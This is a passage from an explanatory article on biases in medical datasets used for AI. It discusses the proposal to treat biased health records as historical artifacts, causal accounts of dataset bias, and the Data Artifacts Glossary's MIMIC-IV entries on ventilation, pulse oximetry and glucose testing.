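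Chen and colleagues suggest that notes capture patients better in a setting that the patients' group uses regularly. This doesn't fit their results, because they describe publicly insured patients as the more regular users of intensive care, yet the model made more errors for those patients.

The chest X-ray study, *CheXclusion* by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues (2020), measured the share of patients with a disease whom the model correctly flagged, which depends less directly on how common the disease is. In the one dataset with insurance information, this share was lower for women than for men on 10 of 13 disease labels. Patients on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, also fared worse on 10 of 13.

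These gaps could have come from the labels. The researchers counted a disease as absent if the radiology report didn't mention it, so differences in how thorough the reports were could affect the results. Small samples could also have caused the gaps. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that a group's share of the cases was usually not significantly correlated with the size of its gap, and suggested that adding patients might not be enough. But each test compared at most 14 labels, so only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. Combining three datasets produced smaller gaps, which suggests that records from other hospitals can help where more records from the same hospital would not.

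Sample size can also affect results in either direction. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) reports that white patients were the largest group in the intensive-care data but did not have the best accuracy, while smaller ethnic groups tended to have the highest or lowest accuracy. *Generalization in Healthcare AI* (2024) tested a clinical language model and found that it was worse at ranking government-insured patients by their risk of returning to hospital than at ranking privately insured ones. The government-insured group was about half the size of the privately insured group and had a readmission rate of 20.3%, compared with 11.2% for the privately insured. It probably also included many older people on Medicare, who may be harder to rank because so many of them are at high risk.

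A model can provide better evidence of unequal care when researchers have two measures to compare. Harrison describes a 2021 study in which researchers trained a model on knee X-rays and patients' reports of pain instead of radiologists' diagnoses. The model predicted pain better than doctors did and found signs of disease in Black patients' knees that radiologists may have overlooked. Obermeyer and colleagues could likewise detect the bias in spending because they had separate information on patients' health.

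### Finding the cause of a gap

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, set out what a developer needs to know before correcting a biased set of medical images. They divide the information in an image into signs of disease, x_Z, and features that reveal the patient's group, x_A. If y is the recorded diagnosis, the dataset is unbiased when:

p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A)

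In other words, once the signs of disease are known, knowing the patient's group should not help anyone predict the diagnosis on file.

This condition can fail in three ways. The disease may look different in different groups, for example because one clinic refers patients for scans at a later stage. It may be more common in one group. Or the people or software assigning the labels may treat the groups differently. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in some languages.

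Each problem may need a different remedy, but opposing causal explanations can fit the same data. In the invented example, rates of 8% and 5% could reflect a real difference in disease, which a model should preserve, or a difference in testing, which it should not. Jones and Glocker therefore want a domain expert to draw the possible causal pathways and decide which are unfair. That decision is partly ethical, because a real difference in disease might itself result from poor access to care, yet a model that ignored it would underestimate the risk to the group with more disease.

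Equal accuracy doesn't prove that care is equal, because the same underdiagnosis can reduce a model's accuracy for a group with one kind of image but not with another. Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on correct labels. The models became less accurate for that group when the images made group membership easy to detect, as chest X-rays do. When membership was harder to detect, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the models could apply what they had learned from the correctly labelled group.

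Historical research can supply some of the missing knowledge. Old guidelines show whom doctors were supposed to test, insurance rules show who would have had to pay, and interviews with staff may explain why a clinic stopped recording a measurement. Such evidence can rule out some explanations and make others more likely. The kidney equation was an unusually easy case because its published formula showed exactly how race changed the result. Researchers have no such formula for how often doctors dismissed patients' symptoms, or for how many people stayed at home because they expected that to happen.

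Past changes in testing can also provide a better comparison. Suppose the clinics in the invented example had started testing everyone in group B. If the recorded rate then rose from 5% to 10%, and nothing else explained the rise, the earlier records had missed half the cases. If it stayed at 5%, the lower rate was real. Where testing has not changed in this way, someone will have to test a random sample of the people the clinics did not test.

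## How other researchers received and used the idea

### Early responses

Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University, who had written the 2022 paper on medical machine learning with Ghassemi, was one of the first to comment on the article. Nsoesie told Ouyang that the main benefit of treating biased data as artifacts was attention to context. Records of lung cancer patients at a hospital in Uganda might be biased in different ways from those of similar patients in the United States, and a developer who knows the local circumstances can train a model that serves those patients better. Nsoesie added that a dataset's history can help expose discriminatory practices that are hard to see in an algorithm, and could lead to policies that remove their causes.

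This was a friendly comment from a past co-author, but it also suggests why the approach takes so much work. If biases differ from place to place, a history compiled for one hospital may be wrong for another. A developer who had traced the race multiplier through American kidney records would have to start again in Europe, where the laboratories' federation handled the multiplier differently.

In a half-page letter published in the journal on 30 November 2023, Azizi and colleagues warn that AI trained on records with missing racial and ethnic data is inherently biased and likely to widen inequities for underrepresented groups. They write that an algorithm whose bias aligns with existing injustice leads to more discrimination.

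The letter describes the proposal as treating "AI-generated patterns" as artifacts, whereas Ouyang and Ferryman mostly apply the word to the data. The difference matters because a pattern in a model's output can come from how the model was trained as well as from the clinic. For example, the hospital-death model's uneven errors may only have reflected different death rates.

On 27 June 2024 Ferryman presented the idea in the keynote at the Society for Imaging Informatics annual meeting in National Harbor, Maryland. According to AuntMinnie, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more AI software for medical images than any other type, so imaging specialists have a large stake in how the agency regulates it. Ferryman encouraged them to help improve methods for evaluating bias, and pointed to a tool from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center for identifying and reducing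 it. Ferryman also wanted health equity to be designed into health technology from the start, because checking finished tools for bias comes late.

The talk also covered who controls health data. Under the FAIR principles, data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, which favours wide sharing. Indigenous communities developed the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) to govern data about themselves. Ferryman noted that the two sometimes conflict. The artifact approach could run into the same conflict, because outsiders need access to a community's records to study them as evidence, and the community may want a say in who interprets them.

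### The Data Artifacts Glossary

*The Data Artifacts Glossary* (Gameiro, Link Woite and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public catalogue of the biases in particular health datasets, the most direct attempt to put the article into practice. Gameiro and colleagues credited the approach to Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi. Developers already had standard forms for describing a dataset, such as Datasheets for Datasets and the Dataset Nutrition Label, which cover matters such as collection methods and suitable uses. Gameiro and colleagues argue that these forms are too general and too static. If a researcher discovers years later that a hospital's devices gave wrong readings for some patients, the form won't include that.

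The team chose the glossary's categories using a procedure inspired by the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and then revise them over several rounds until they largely agree. Each member listed possible sources of bias in health data. The team then combined the lists, reviewed the existing forms, and discussed drafts until it reached a consensus. Its members included clinicians, computer scientists, data scientists, project managers, education specialists and legal experts. Ferryman had asked for anthropologists, sociologists and historians. The paper mentions none of these among the team's professions, though its authors' affiliations include a philosophy department. The consensus is therefore reasonable evidence that the categories make sense to people who work with hospital data, but weaker evidence that they cover what a historian would look for.

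Anyone can propose a change to the glossary, which is on GitHub, a site where programmers share and edit code. Gameiro and colleagues took the process from open-source software projects such as Linux. A contributor submits a "pull request", a proposed edit that everyone can see and comment on. Maintainers chosen for their expertise and commitment to unbiased AI manage the review, and the site keeps a history of every change. People who don't write code can fill in a form, and a developer adds their suggestion.

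The team tried the design on MIMIC-IV, which holds records of more than 70,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers searched published research on the database for biases and sorted them into categories.

| Category | What it covers | Example from MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Participants not missing at random | Groups of patients who are absent or underrepresented | Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received invasive ventilation less often than white patients |
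| Validity of data points | Measurements distorted by devices or recording methods | Pulse oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black and Hispanic patients |
| Data not missing at random | Uneven testing and recording | The frequency of glucose tests varied with sex, ethnicity and proficiency in English |
| Miscellaneous | Other influences, such as a hospital's location or the medical practices of the period | To be added |

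Leo Anthony Celi, the last author of the glossary paper, also co-wrote the studies behind all three examples. This overlap is unsurprising because Celi works at the MIT laboratory that maintains the database, but it means the examples don't test how well the review process handles findings from outsiders.

### Ventilation

Abdelmalek, Angriman and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Patient Race and Ethnicity and Use of Invasive Ventilation*, followed 38,258 intensive-care patients who were receiving oxygen but not yet invasive ventilation, in which a machine breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. About 9% later received invasive ventilation. After adjustment for patients' characteristics at the start and during their stay, the rate was 18% lower for Asian patients than for white patients, 22% lower for Black patients and 30% lower for Hispanic patients.

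These are large differences, but it is unclear whether they harmed anyone. For the average patient, the lower rates made no difference to the chance of dying within 28 days. The researchers also estimated how the odds of death would change for patients breathing pure oxygen through a high-flow nasal tube if every group were ventilated at the same rate as white patients. For Hispanic patients, the odds would be 0.94 times as high (95% credible interval 0.89 to 1.01), and the estimates for Black and Asian patients were closer to 1. Healio's *Invasive ventilation used less among Asian, Black, Hispanic patients* (2024) reports these figures as a lower likelihood of death, but all three intervals include 1, which means no change. The results could also mean that doctors were too quick to ventilate some white patients.

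Gameiro and colleagues describe this entry without mentioning the mortality results or that 48% of the patients came from a different database, eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. They suggest that the cause may be implicit bias or a difference in how doctors assess symptoms. Inaccurate oximeters could also contribute, because a doctor who sees a falsely high oxygen reading has less reason to start ventilation.

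The entry is also in an odd category, because the patients were treated differently, not missing from MIMIC-IV. The category would make sense for a study of only ventilated patients, which would include too few Black and Hispanic patients. But a developer predicting which patients need a ventilator would have a different problem, because the records show whom doctors chose to ventilate. None of the four categories is specifically for unequal treatment, which is mainly what Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi want developers to look for. The bills behind the spending algorithm would be equally hard to categorize.

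Doctors rely largely on expert opinion to decide when to ventilate patients. According to Healio, Abdelmalek and colleagues proposed "physiologic thresholds to guide decision-making" and measures against implicit bias, neither of which involves AI. This is close to the goal of the artifact approach, which is for patterns in data to prompt changes in clinical practice.

### Pulse oximetry

Pulse oximeters measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. An arterial blood gas test is more reliable but requires drawing blood from an artery. Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, compared the two in 87,971 hospital encounters. They matched the first blood gas test from each encounter with the latest oximeter reading from the five minutes before it. A patient had "hidden hypoxemia" if the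 oximeter showed a saturation of at least 88% but the blood test showed less than 88%.

This happened to 6.8% of Black patients, 6.0% of Hispanic patients, 4.9% of white patients and 4.8% of Asian patients. The difference was larger when the oximeter read 93 to 96%, with hidden hypoxemia in 10.9% of Black patients and 6.5% of white patients. About 21% of the Black patients with hidden hypoxemia died in hospital, compared with 15% of those without it. Wong and colleagues caution that low oxygen may have made these patients sicker, or that severe illness may have made the oximeter less accurate.

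The study drew on five databases, and only 5% of the encounters came from MIMIC-IV. The study is good evidence about oximeters in American hospitals, but the glossary presents its result as a finding from MIMIC-IV, where the error could be larger or smaller.

Wong and colleagues blame manufacturers for not testing and calibrating oximeters on enough people with different skin colours. In 2013, the FDA required that at least 15% of the people in a test sample have diverse skin pigmentation, but only two of them had to have dark skin.

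Gameiro and colleagues use this entry to show how the glossary could help. A developer whose model depends heavily on oxygen saturation might learn about the problem and use blood gas measurements instead. These are more accurate, but Wong and colleagues also found that hospitals did not test all groups equally often. White patients had a blood gas test in 5.6% of encounters, Asian patients in 3.4%, Black patients in 2.8% and Hispanic patients in 1.9%. In the pooled records, Black patients accounted for 54% of encounters with Black or white patients, but only 36% of those with a blood gas test. A developer who kept only patients with a blood gas test would therefore lose a disproportionate number of Black patients.

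Some of this gap may come from pooling the databases. Two, from Emory Healthcare and Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, covered every hospital unit, while the other three covered intensive care, where blood gas tests are more common. If a larger share of Black patients than white patients were in the Atlanta data, Black patients would appear to get fewer tests even if each unit treated everyone alike. However, the researchers report that white patients were more likely to have a first test despite similar scores for heart and lung failure. After a first test, the groups had later ones at similar rates.

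Blood gas tests are also invasive. Wong and colleagues call greater use of them "merely a stopgap" and want manufacturers to design devices that work for everyone. The glossary's example addresses the developer's problem, but the hospital would still be using the same oximeters.

### Glucose testing

The third entry has the weakest evidence of unequal care. Teotia, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in monitoring*, studied 24,927 patients in MIMIC-IV with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood glucose unstable. They found no significant difference in who had a glucose test on the first day. After that, Hispanic patients were tested about 11% more often than white patients, and Black patients 6% more often. Men were tested 6% more often than women, and patients proficient in English 8% more often than those with limited English. The researchers describe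 these differences as small.

Gameiro and colleagues suggest that staff find it harder to explain the procedure to patients who speak little English and so test them less. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Hispanic patients had more tests than white patients, especially since Teotia and colleagues report in a 2023 preprint that only 39% of the Hispanic patients were proficient in English. About 18% of Black patients and 18% of Hispanic patients had diabetes, compared with 11% of white patients. Diabetes is a medical reason for more testing, and the statistical adjustment may not have removed all of its influence.

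*Potential source of bias in AI models* (2025) found a similar pattern for lactate, which doctors measure in sepsis patients to judge how ill they are. Among 15,601 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV, the odds of a lactate test on the first day were 19% higher for Black patients than for white patients. Recorded lactate levels were slightly higher in non-white patients, so doctors may have had good reason to test. But in the older MIMIC-III, Black and Hispanic patients had slightly fewer blood pressure readings than white patients. Test counts are therefore a poor guide to who received worse care unless researchers also know why doctors ordered the tests.

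Even small differences in testing can affect a model, because developers often fill in a missing result with a normal value. Teotia and colleagues cite a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 approaches to predicting risk from health records did not mention missing data. They recommend that developers run simple regressions on who gets tested, and how often, before they build a model. This takes little work and would give an interdisciplinary group a specific pattern to investigate. They also suggest adding the frequency of testing as an input, which is riskier because, if language barriers reduce testing, the model could learn to treat those barriers as a sign of good health.

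### From a catalogue to an investigation

The glossary carries out part of the 2023 proposal. It puts social explanations next to statistical faults, so a developer who looks up glucose testing also reads about language barriers. New teams don't have to search the literature on MIMIC-IV from the beginning, and later researchers can correct an entry.

The explanations in the pilot came from published studies and the team's suggestions, and most remain hypotheses. Under the 2023 proposal, an interdisciplinary group would test them. For the glucose entry, the group might interview nurses at Beth Israel Deaconess or compare shifts with and without an interpreter. The glossary has a place to record the answer but doesn't describe how to find it.

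A technical workaround can be consistent with the proposal, since Ferryman's multiple sclerosis example also includes one. But the developer in that example first has to learn about the history of underdiagnosis, whereas the developer in the oximetry example only needs to know that the device is inaccurate, which they could have learned from an ordinary technical manual.

Gameiro and colleagues acknowledge that the glossary depends on steady contributions from its users, who have their own biases and differ in expertise. It can list possible remedies, but users have to choose and apply them. Its categories are provisional. The researchers hope that MIMIC's more than 70,000 users will contribute and that other datasets will get their own glossaries.

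In December 2025, ten months after the paper came out, the main branch of the project's GitHub repository contained only one file, an introduction titled *The Bias Glossary*. The team keeps the entries on a separate wiki, so the single file doesn't show that the project has stopped. In the introduction, the team still invited readers to share biases they had found in MIMIC, the only dataset named. The team described the project as "bias-centered" and never used the word "artifact", so a contributor who started there would learn little about the archaeological idea in the published paper.

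### Citations without much use

Little explicit criticism of the 2023 article has been published, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because researchers who find a proposal impractical seldom write a paper to say so. A citation can be weak evidence too. *Generative AI in Medicine*, a long review by Shanmugam, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) that Ghassemi co-wrote, cites the article once. The article is one of 22 works cited for a single sentence about how biases in medical datasets can spread to AI models, with no mention of studying those biases as evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose paper is the first of the 22, had demonstrated a case of such spread in 2019.

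The review focuses more on technical remedies. It reports that synthetic images can make up for gaps in a dataset and make a diagnostic model fairer. It also describes a study in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to write case descriptions of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The model described the patient as Black 97% of the time, which exaggerates a real racial difference in who gets the disease. Shanmugam and colleagues expect that better prompts and careful auditing can reduce such errors. Someone taking the artifact approach would also want to know where the exaggeration came from, for instance whether the cases used to teach medical students already overstate the link between race and the disease.

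Some of the review's other suggestions are closer to the 2023 article. Shanmugam and colleagues propose using language models to detect clinicians' biases in medical notes, and urge researchers to think about equity when choosing a problem. For the second point, they cite several works, including *Ethical Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a 2021 paper that Ferryman and Ghassemi wrote with four others.
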